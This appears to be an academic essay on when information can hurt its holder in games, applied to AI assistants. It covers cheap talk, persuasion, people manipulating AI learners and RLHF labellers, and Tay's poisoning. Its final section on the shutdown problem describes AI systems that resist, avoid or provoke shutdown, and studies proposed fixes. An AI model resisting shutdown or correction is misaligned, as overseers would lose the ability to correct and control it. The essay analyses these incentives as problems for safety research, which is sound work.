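Ignorance is also a risky form of commitment for anyone overseeing an AI. The boss in the example accepts the employee's project without being able to judge it, which benefits her only because the project is worth 8 to her. If it were worth less than 5, she would do better to investigate herself, even though the employee would then do nothing. The example is therefore a poor argument for keeping people uninformed about an AI whose aims they have not been able to check.

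### Where the harm cannot arise

Conflict alone doesn't produce these losses. In a two-player zero-sum game, information that reaches only one player never lowers her equilibrium payoff, even if her opponent knows she has it. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a short proof. The informed player can ignore her signal, so she keeps every strategy she had before and gains new ones, while her opponent's strategies stay the same. Her equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does, so the extra strategies cannot lower it.

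The opponent's knowledge makes no difference, because the guarantee already allows for the most damaging response. The follower in the market, however, can't guarantee itself any profit, because a leader that made 1 unit would drive the price to 0. The follower earns 1/9 when the firms choose at the same time only because flooding the market would hurt the leader too. Seeing the leader's quantity doesn't lower the follower's guarantee, but it changes how much profit the leader finds it worthwhile to leave the follower.

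In a zero-sum game, a player can still lose from news that reaches both sides. Lehrer and Rosenberg give an example with two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 chooses left or right. In both states, player 2 pays player 1 one unit if the choices are top and left. In the second state, player 2 also pays one unit if the choices are bottom and right. All other combinations pay nothing.

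If neither player knows the state, player 1 can guarantee 1/3 on average by choosing top one time in three. If only player 1 knows it, she chooses top in the first state and bottom in the second, and gets 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does. If both know it, player 2 always chooses right in the first state, so player 1 gets nothing there. She can get only 1/2 in the second state, which makes her average 1/4. She does worse because player 2 also learns the state, not because he knows she has learned it.

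Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that making news given to both sides more detailed can alternately help and harm a player, with no limit on the size of these effects. When just one side receives the news, the only restriction is that more detail never harms that side.

An adviser who has to speak to both sides of a zero-sum game can sometimes help one of them by choosing what to reveal. In an example by Mattsson and colleagues, the game has four equally likely states. The payoffs depend only on the defender's choice in two states and only on the attacker's choice in the other two. If the adviser always reveals the state, each side wins when its own choice matters, and the defender gets 1/2 on average, the same as without advice. If the adviser reveals the state only when the defender's choice matters, the defender gets 3/4 on average.

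At the other extreme, better information can't lower the best joint payoff in a common-payoff game. A loss like the follower's therefore requires players whose interests partly align and partly conflict.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which more information benefits everybody. The condition is that, among all the payoff combinations the players could reach with the better information by following some joint plan, one is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more.

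Common-payoff games meet this condition, and so do games in which the players' payoffs differ in size but are highest in the same outcome. For example, finding a lost hiker may be worth more to her brother than to the guide who searches with him, but it is the best outcome for both. A problem with only one decision maker also meets the condition, so Blackwell's comparison of signals is a special case. Games that meet the condition, including common-payoff games, can still have other, worse equilibria.

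*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* describes a card game by Bassan and others that fails the condition. Somebody draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 names one. Each receives $2 if they name the same colour. Otherwise, the one who is right receives $6 and the other nothing.

When neither has seen the card, player 2 names the colour player 1 did not name, and each can expect $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and receive $2 each, so looking at the card leaves both poorer. No outcome is best for both, because each player would most like to be the only one who is right.

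Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. If a range of possible payoffs contains no outcome that is best for everybody, then, under some technical conditions, there is a game with those payoffs in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information. An assistance game meets the condition for the guarantee because the human and the AI have identical payoffs. If their payoffs differed, the guarantee would still hold as long as one joint policy remained best for both. But if the human wanted to stop a plan that the AI would rather carry out, no joint policy would be best for both, and the guarantee would no longer apply. A loss would then be possible, though not certain in any particular game.

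In a separate case, a well-informed player may earn less than a poorly informed rival. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe two players who each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets θ. A player who invests alone gets θ − 1, and a player who stays out gets 0. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. Player 1 knows θ. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.75.

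In equilibrium, player 1 invests unless θ is −1, and player 2 follows the signal. When θ is 0.75, player 1 invests without knowing whether player 2 will join in, and gets 0.25 on average. Player 2 never invests alone and gets 0.375. Awaya and Krishna distinguish this result from a negative value of information, because they compare the two players' payoffs with each other rather than one player's payoffs with and without the information.

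### What the other players know

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that these examples compare equilibria of two different games. The leader knows whether the follower will see its quantity, and behaves differently in each case. Neyman argues that the two situations should be parts of a single larger game. He proves that if only one player's information improves within that game, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

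The market example shows what this means. Suppose that chance decides whether the follower sees the leader's quantity. The leader knows the probability λ that it does, but not whether it actually has. The leader must therefore choose one quantity for both cases. In equilibrium it makes

x = 1/(3 − λ)

The follower produces (1 − x)/2 in either case, because it can work out the leader's choice without looking. Its profit is the square of that quantity. If λ is 1/2, the leader produces 0.4 and the follower earns 0.09, whether or not it sees anything. Seeing does the follower no harm, as Neyman's result requires. But 0.09 is less than the 1/9 (about 0.11) it would earn if the leader were sure that nobody was watching. The follower's profit falls steadily from 1/9 to 1/16 as λ rises from 0 to 1. The follower loses because the leader suspects it of looking, so it loses just as much when it sees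 nothing.

If nobody else suspects that a player has become better informed, the others don't react, and Good's theorem applies again. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, tests this by comparing three versions of one game. A player gets 2 without information about the state, 1 when the opponent knows that the player has it, and 3 when the opponent wrongly believes that the player doesn't. The other examples follow the same pattern:

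| Who receives the information | No information | Information in secret | Information the others know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower in the market | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| The defender with an AI adviser | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| The farmer who hears the forecast | 7.07 | 8.54 | 5 |
| The boss who does her own research | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| The card player who speaks first | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| The player in Liu's game | 2 | 3 | 1 |
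| The AI whose contractor prepares the action | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Suppose instead that each player gets the information in secret. The follower gains nothing, because it would have predicted its rival's quantity correctly anyway. The farmer shares after bad news and keeps all 100 sacks after good news. The boss gets her preferred project when she finds it and the employee's project when she doesn't. The card player names the true colour, and the other player, who thinks this is a blind guess, names the wrong one. If the other player knows that the first has seen the card, copying the first player's answer is safer, and each gets $2.

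The information is the same in the last two columns, but its value is always negative when the other players know that somebody is informed and never negative when they don't. The harm therefore comes from their knowledge, not from what the informed player learns.

Liu attributes the loss to a link between the player's decision to become informed and the opponent's choice of strategy. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* similarly describes competitors as part of a decision maker's environment, and notes that investigating another part of it may change what they do. Schwarz's woman at the window has the same problem with a predictor instead of a competitor, because the contents of the boxes depend on whether the predictor expected her to look.

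Liu shows that even secret information can have a negative value for a player who has only a range of probabilities and chooses the option with the best worst case. A signal can widen that range. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a bent one whose probability of landing heads is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The player may bet on the fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so the player accepts.

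Now somebody tells the player, before the bet, whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, the probability that the fair coin shows heads equals the bent coin's unknown probability of heads, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. In the worst case, the bet loses 1.5 on average. If the coins landed differently, the range and the worst case are the same. The player therefore refuses the bet after either report, and gives up 0.5 by hearing it. No opponent is involved. Good's theorem fails here because the player doesn't maximise an expected payoff.

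For players who choose between two games, Neyman's objection correctly identifies the cause of the loss but doesn't show that the loss is imaginary. A firm that puts up a camera in full view of its rival is making such a choice. A company that sells an AI with a policy of consulting people probably is too, because customers and others who deal with the AI can observe how it behaves. The contractor in the running example needs to see it consult somebody only a few times to learn that careless work will be checked. A designer choosing the policy should therefore count the contractor's response. Once the contractor has finished, the AI itself can take the work as given, and Neyman's comparison is the right one for that decision.

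## The case that a strategic human will distort the signal

The follower, the defender and the farmers all received true information, and lost because of how others reacted to it. An AI that learns from a human has a further problem, because she can choose what to tell it. Benavoli and colleagues proved that she has no reason to mislead the AI if she shares its payoff. If her aims differ even slightly, she may have a reason to mislead it, and the AI has to work out how much of what she says it can believe.

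### What a biased sender can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose an AI decides how much money to give a project. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The project's manager knows θ but always wants b more than that. If the AI gives an amount a, its loss is (a − θ)² and hers is (a − θ − b)².

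If the AI believed whatever she said, she would ask for θ + b. An AI that expected this would subtract b from every request, and she would then ask for θ + 2b. No exact figure is credible, because she could always gain by naming a slightly higher one. A vague statement can be credible, though, if the next higher one would bring her far more money than she wants.

Suppose, then, that she says only which of several intervals contains θ. The AI does best to give the midpoint of the interval she names. She will name the right one only if, at each boundary θₙ between two intervals, she likes the two midpoints equally. The amount she wants there, θₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

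θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ]

This is the same as

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 for the intervals to fit between 0 and 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the extra lengths come to 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so she can use at most two. They are 0.3 and 0.7 long. She can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the AI then gives 0.15 or 0.65. A manager whose project needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

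The AI's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.0308. Without a message, it would give 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.0833. Knowing θ would reduce its loss to 0, so a small bias removes more than a third of the value of what she knows. If her bias is 0.25 or more, even two intervals aren't possible, and she can convey nothing.

The manager is worse off too. Her average loss is always the AI's plus b², so at a bias of 0.1 it is about 0.041. It would be 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth, so before learning θ she would choose to commit.

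Sobel and Crawford prove that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions, and that the best of them conveys more information as the two players' preferences become more similar. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

In the babbling equilibrium, the AI gives the manager 0.5 whatever she says. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes an argument against expecting this equilibrium. A manager whose project needs nothing wants 0.1, so she would rather admit that it needs nothing and receive 0 than receive 0.5. Since her bias is upwards, the AI has good reason to believe her. In the equilibrium with two intervals, she gains nothing by admitting it, because she gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

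A sender can convey some information even when what they want doesn't depend on the facts. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. Each good is worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and only the seller knows how much. If the seller says which good is better, the probability of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, because they earn the same from both. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust. A seller with a slightly higher commission on one good would recommend that one every time.

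### A sender who chooses the evidence

The manager can only talk. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that a sender can do better for herself if she can commit in advance to how she will produce evidence.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

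If the prosecutor could only assert that defendants were guilty, the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would get him convictions in 30% of cases. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. A judge who sees incriminating evidence therefore puts the chance of guilt at 1/2, which makes convicting no worse than acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

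The judge is right about the 30 guilty people and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time. She would also be right 70% of the time if she had no evidence and acquitted everybody. The evidence replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, so it is worth nothing to her, even though it is true and she interprets it perfectly.

If the judge minded wrongful convictions more, and convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor would incriminate as many innocent people as possible while still leaving her 90% sure. She would again be indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and would again gain nothing.

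A human who decides which documents or test results an AI sees is in a position like the prosecutor's, if the AI knows how she selects them. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that making the sender's and receiver's preferences more similar can lead the sender to reveal less, which is the opposite of what happens in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Distortion alone can reduce the value of an advisory signal to 0 but not below it, so neither the manager nor the prosecutor makes the value negative. Good's proof applies when the receiver knows how the sender chooses her messages and is free to ignore them. The sender, unlike the leader in the market, also has no other way to hurt the receiver. The value can be negative only if the receiver misunderstands the sender or if its listening changes something besides what she says.

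### Taking messages at face value

Suppose the AI in the funding example gives the manager whatever she asks for. She asks for θ + b, so the AI's loss is b². When her bias b is 0.4, the AI loses 0.16, almost twice the 0.0833 it would lose by ignoring her.

At a bias of 0.1, however, the credulous AI loses only 0.01, less than the 0.0308 lost by an AI that understands her. Believing her lets her make the decision, and she chooses nearly what the AI would want. The AI that understands her can't do as well, because if she made an exact request, it would want to subtract 0.1. Believing her becomes worse than ignoring her when the bias exceeds about 0.29, so an AI that doesn't know her bias can't tell which is better.

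The judge can end up worse off than with no evidence if she treats all incriminating evidence as proof and never asks how the prosecutor obtained it. He would then choose an investigation that incriminates everybody. She would convict every defendant and be right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored the evidence.

### When people change what they do

Many AI systems learn from what people do as well as from what they say. People tend to hide information that others could later use against them, so a person who knows that an AI is watching may change her behaviour. Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect. In planned economies, a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher one the next year, so managers had a reason to produce less than they easily could.

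Suppose a program sells one ticket a day to the same customer for two days. Each ticket is worth 10 to her or each is worth 4, with equal probability, and only she knows which. If the program keeps no record of what she does, it should charge 10 each day. It then sells a ticket half the time and earns an average of 10 over the two days. Charging 4 would guarantee a sale each day but bring in only 8.

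Now suppose the program remembers the first day, and she knows it. If she pays 10 on the first day, she will face a price of 10 on the second and gain nothing. If she refuses and the program infers that a ticket is worth only 4 to her, she can buy the second one for 4 and gain 6. In equilibrium, a customer who values tickets at 10 buys at that price on the first day at most one time in three. She refuses so often that the program doesn't lower its price after a refusal.

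A program that charges 10 on the first day can now expect to earn at most 6.67 in total. It can expect to earn 9 by charging 4 on the first day, when the customer will buy regardless of how much she values the ticket, and 10 on the second. That is still 1 less than a program with no memory would earn. The memory has negative value even though the program has a perfect model of the customer and can ignore its records. The program would earn more if it could commit in advance to ignoring them, but once the first day is over it has no reason to keep that commitment.

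In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that such behaviour has limits. They study a regulator that pays people to make greener choices and offers more to those who need more persuading. A commuter who would happily take the train might drive for a while to look like someone who needs a large subsidy. In earlier models, people could simply report a false profile, so the regulator appeared very easy to exploit. Here, the regulator learns from past choices, so to mislead it the commuter has to keep driving when she would prefer the train.

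Araldo and colleagues prove an upper bound on what a person can gain by pretending to be a different type. The bound tightens as the types become harder for the regulator to tell apart. A regulator that is somewhat bad at recognising people may therefore do better than a more accurate one, because people are less likely to gain by pretending. Simulations using data on how Londoners travel showed the same deterrent effect.

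People pretend less often when pretending takes effort or resources, but each pretence then does more harm. A commuter who drives just to look like a driver wastes fuel and adds to the pollution that the subsidy was meant to reduce, which a false answer on a form would not do. An AI whose payoff includes people's losses has to count that waste.

### Committing to listen less

The judge would do better if she could commit to a higher standard of proof than her own preferences call for. Suppose she minds convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally, but commits to convicting only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor can then incriminate far fewer innocent people, about 3 in every 100 defendants, and she is right about 97% of the time. If she could commit to demanding certainty, the investigation that served him best would reveal the whole truth. She has to give up some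 convictions that would look reasonable at the time, but she gets much better evidence.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about data that people can inflate, such as credit scores, product reviews and the text of websites. Suppose an AI divides its time among people who ask for help and wants the hours each person gets to match their need. It sees evidence of need, which people can exaggerate with some effort. The more weight w the AI gives the evidence, the more people gain by exaggerating. A person with gaming ability γ inflates the evidence by wγ, and the effort lowers their own welfare by w²γ/2.

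If everybody had the same gaming ability, the AI could subtract the exaggeration and recover the truth. But if people differ, the AI can't tell a needy person from a skilled exaggerator. Suppose need and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If the AI corrects for the average exaggeration, its average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is what the AI loses by giving too little weight to real differences in need. The second is the error due to differences in gaming ability.

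A naive AI learns from data collected before anyone had a reason to exaggerate, so it takes the evidence at face value. If gaming ability averages 4, its error is 17, compared with 1 for an AI that ignores the evidence.

A more careful AI collects new data after people have adapted, estimates the relationship again, and repeats this until its rule fits the behaviour that the rule produces. It ends up with a weight of about 0.68 and an error of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik prove that an AI that can commit to its rule should use a lower weight, here about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. At 0.68, the AI is already making the best use of the data it gets, so lowering the weight slightly barely increases the error on that data, while the resulting drop in exaggeration improves the data noticeably. But once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the AI's best weight would be 0.74. Without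 commitment, it would switch to that higher weight, and people would expect it to do so.

The gain from commitment is modest in this example, but it can be much larger if the people with the least need are also the best at exaggerating. Frankel and Kartik show that in an extreme case of this kind, re-estimating is almost as bad as ignoring the evidence, while commitment makes the AI almost perfectly accurate.

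They judge the rule by its accuracy alone. An AI that is meant to help these people should also count the effort they put into exaggerating, which leaves the average number of hours unchanged if the AI corrects for it. With an average gaming ability of 4, and with effort and error measured on the same scale, the losses are:

| Weight on the evidence | Error | People's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
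| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.25 |

An AI that understands the exaggeration always gains accuracy from the evidence. But when effort also counts, an AI that keeps re-estimating does worse than one that ignores the evidence. The best weight on the evidence is about 0.31, so the AI should still use it, but much less than its own data would suggest.

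A company with competitors may be unable to commit to giving the data less weight. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that gave too little weight to credit data would lose out to banks that used it fully, so a lower weight might require regulation or an agreement among the banks. The opposite of their advice can also apply if the skill behind the exaggeration is itself valuable. A student who prepares unusually well for an admissions test may also do well at university, and a university that cares enough about this should give the test more weight.

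### Several people, one AI

Unlike an AI that assists one person, an AI that maximises the total payoff of several people doesn't share any individual's payoff. Each person therefore has a reason to influence it, however benevolent it is.

Suppose three flatmates want their home at 18, 19 and 25 degrees, and an AI sets the temperature to the average of what they ask for. If they are all honest, it chooses about 20.7. But the third flatmate can ask for 38 degrees and get 25. If we measure each person's discomfort by the squared distance from the temperature they want, the total is then 85, compared with 30 if the AI had asked nobody and left the heating at 20.

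If all three exaggerate, the result depends on the limits of the dial. On a dial from 15 to 30, two flatmates ask for 15 and the third for 30, which averages to 20 degrees. If the dial goes up to 40, the third asks for 40 and the average rises to 23.3 degrees.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that strategic people can also mislead AI systems that learn from demonstrations. In the method it studies, a robot watches several people carry out a task and looks for goals that would make its own behaviour match the average of theirs. A strategic person can pull that average towards what she wants by exaggerating her likes and dislikes in her demonstration. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding such a demonstration, so a designer can't rely on manipulation being hard to compute.

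An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), tested this in a small simulated grid with two people. The second person did best by demonstrating her real preferences when the first person's tastes were close to hers, but she did better by exaggerating when the first person cared only about something that meant nothing to her. How far an AI can trust one person may therefore depend on what the other people teaching it want.

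No way of combining the demonstrations removes the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a procedure in which nobody can ever gain by acting strategically must either let one person choose or allow only two outcomes. If such a procedure involves chance, it must be a mix of procedures of roughly these kinds. The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences and care only about the final outcome.

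Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from the messages people sent it. Pranksters who knew it was learning, and who had nothing to lose by what they wrote, sent it a great many extreme messages. Within 24 hours, they had taught it to make racist remarks.

As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices respectively. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she has a reason to misrepresent her preferences.

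Now suppose she votes by carrying out an option herself and receiving its value before the group's choice takes effect. An honest vote gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for her second choice gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of all possible preferences give a voter a chance to gain by misrepresenting them when her vote has no direct effect on her, but only one ninth do when she also receives the value of the option she votes for. They also prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, each person does best by being honest, however the AI uses the demonstrations.

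Araldo and colleagues' commuter makes the same sacrifice. It deters people from pretending, but it is wasted whenever they pretend anyway. Collecting evidence this way also takes time, and as the earlier paper points out, a robot that people are still operating serves whoever is at the controls rather than the whole group. Even honest choices show only what each person likes best. If two people have different favourites but both like a third option nearly as much, neither may ever choose it, and the robot won't learn that it is a good compromise.

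Comparing reports can sometimes deter people from lying about a fact they all know. Wolitzky describes a receiver with two informed advisers and one action that both advisers consider the worst. If the receiver takes that action whenever their reports differ, neither adviser can gain by lying alone. This is of little use for learning what a person wants, because nobody else knows that as well as she does.

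### The price of truthfulness

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labellers compare pairs of answers, an algorithm infers from their choices how good different answers are, and the developer trains the model to give answers that score well. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where labellers care how the finished model behaves. It calls an algorithm strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report.

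One of the paper's examples has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeller cares only about politeness and the second only about accuracy. One answer scores 1/2 on both, and the other scores 3/4 for politeness and 0 for accuracy. If both labellers are honest, the algorithm chooses the balanced answer, because its total value is 1 rather than 3/4. The first labeller can do better by pretending to dislike accuracy as strongly as the second likes it. The two reports on accuracy then cancel out, and the algorithm chooses the politer answer. The first labeller gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the second gets 0 instead of 1/2.

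Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing method, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. She does this by overstating her preference about a feature of the answers that no labeller, including her, really cares about.

They also prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof algorithm will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit. The proof treats the algorithm as a voting rule and applies Gibbard's theorem, which implies that a strategyproof algorithm must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed answers. The labeller it follows may want the opposite of what all the others want, or the two fixed answers may be worthless to everybody.

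This is a worst-case result, and labellers who broadly agree would lose much less. The proof also allows labellers to have any preferences. In the heating example, where each flatmate wants the temperature as close as possible to their own ideal, an AI could choose the median request, which is 19 degrees if everybody is honest. The flatmate who wants 25 can't change it by asking for 38, and the other two can't gain by exaggerating either.

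Kleine Buening and colleagues build an algorithm on this idea. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. A labeller can still gain a little by exploiting errors in the estimates, but this gain shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons. With enough labellers and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible one.

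The guarantee holds only if the model can vary each feature independently. The two answers in the example above break this condition, because the model can be more polite there only by being less accurate. Labellers with different priorities are most likely to disagree about such trade-offs, so the guarantee may not hold in some of the cases where they have the most to gain by misreporting.

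## The case that shutdown should not depend on what the signal is worth

An AI that has reason to doubt what people tell it also has reason to doubt them when they press the off switch. If it defers only because it expects to gain, it will stop deferring once it expects to lose, for example because the human makes too many mistakes. Some researchers therefore argue that an AI should stop when told to, whatever it infers from the order.

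The AI's estimate can also be wrong through no fault of the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible goals can remove the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose a plan's true value U is −1, but because of such a mistake the AI is certain that U lies between 0.5 and 2. A press may convince it that U is close to 0.5, but never that U is negative, because it gave negative values no probability. The AI therefore carries on with the plan if the switch is advisory. If the switch is binding, the AI expects to gain nothing by leaving it within her reach, and to lose something if she might press it by mistake.

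*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist any attempt to switch it off and stop it drugging them. Uncertainty about what people want makes an AI correctable only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers.

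In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) adds that an AI might pursue exactly what people want today, but people might later want something else. If the shutdown button always worked, they could then shut the AI down and build another.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues ask for a goal that meets five conditions. The AI must shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button. It must have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. Any agents it builds must also shut down when the button is pressed. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

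The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the AI expects a payoff of 10 if nobody presses the button and receives s for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 1/2. The AI can lower that chance to 1/10 or raise it to 9/10, but either effort reduces its payoff by 1 if it stays on. It expects 5 + 0.5s if it leaves the button alone, 8.1 + 0.1s if it makes a press less likely, and 0.9 + 0.9s if it makes one more likely. It therefore tries to prevent a press if s is below 7.75 and tries to cause one if s is above 10.25. If the effort did not reduce its payoff, it would leave the button alone only at exactly s = 10, and that figure would change whenever the payoff it expected from staying on changed.

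Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, proposed continually adjusting s so that the AI always expects shutting down to be worth as much as carrying on. Soares and colleagues show that, until someone presses the button, such an AI behaves as if nobody ever will. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to the button too.

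The AI may also have a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails, so it expects 5. If it arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it now stays on only when it earns 10, and its compensation for shutting down rises to 10 as well.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proves three theorems that extend these difficulties to agents that don't maximise an expected payoff. In the first, an AI can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely, and its choice affects nothing else. It will make a press less likely if it prefers to stay on, and more likely if it prefers to shut down.

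The theorem assumes six things about the AI. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better, and is indifferent to shifts of probability between things it likes equally. It thinks at least one step ahead, and it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Training an AI to dislike interference would violate the last condition, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough.

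The second theorem concerns AIs with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the AI either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an AI finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the AI can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. An AI that cares enough about its results to be useful will therefore usually care whether somebody shuts it down.

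According to the third theorem, even a slightly patient AI will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and a more patient AI will give up more. Patience also makes an AI useful, so making it less patient for safety makes it less useful.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* proposes giving an AI incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between a job in a hospital and one in an orchestra may have no preference, and may still have none if the orchestra offers slightly more money. If they had been indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer the orchestra. Thornley's AI would lack a preference in the same way between runs of different lengths. It would prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between 5 facts in a long run and 1 in a short one.

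The proposal's central rule is that the AI never chooses an option that is worse than another for some shutdown times and better for none. Suppose the AI would find 4 facts if shut down early and 10 if shut down late, with equal probability. By giving up one fact whether shutdown is early or late, it could reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1/10. An AI that maximised the expected number of facts would do this, because the average rises from 7 to 8.4. Thornley's AI would refuse, because it would find 3 facts instead of 4 if shut down early, and 9 instead of 10 if shut down late.

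The rule doesn't forbid an agent from interfering with shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and others trained agents to collect coins in small grids and to show no preference between games of different lengths. The grids contained a button that delayed the end of the game. An ideal agent of this kind makes each available length equally likely, so when there are two, it delays the end half the time.

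### Obedience before everything else

Another approach is to let the AI care about shutdown, but to rank obedience above all its other aims. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides the AI's goal into five parts, in this order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
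5. Do the task.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these parts. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower parts can make up for failing to wait. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, the other scores lie between −1 and 1, and the smallest possible penalty for a harmful side effect is 0.5. Weights of 200, 110, 100, 80 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the AI acts without permission instead of waiting, it loses 400 points on the first part and gains at most 300 on the others, of which only 20 come from the task.

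Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI with this goal always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, no matter how error-prone the human is or what either of them knows. In the running example, it would defer even to a human who pressed at random, because the value of her signal affects only the last and least heavily weighted part of its goal.

A real AI would have to learn these scores, and Nayebi proves that small errors in learning or planning lead to a correspondingly small chance of failure. With the weights above, the chance is at most 7% per point of error, and a point of error in the learned scores counts as four. The bound becomes useless at about 14 points, less than 2% of the range of the total score. It also depends on the largest error in any possible situation, which would be hard to measure.

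The result for longer interactions covers copies and successors if they inherit the same five parts. But the weights must then also outweigh anything that might follow from a single choice. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the weight on waiting can't ensure this if the AI values the next step at least half as much as the present one. He suggests capping the rewards instead. Most useful agents would value the next step more than that, so this limitation affects the same agents as Thornley's third theorem.

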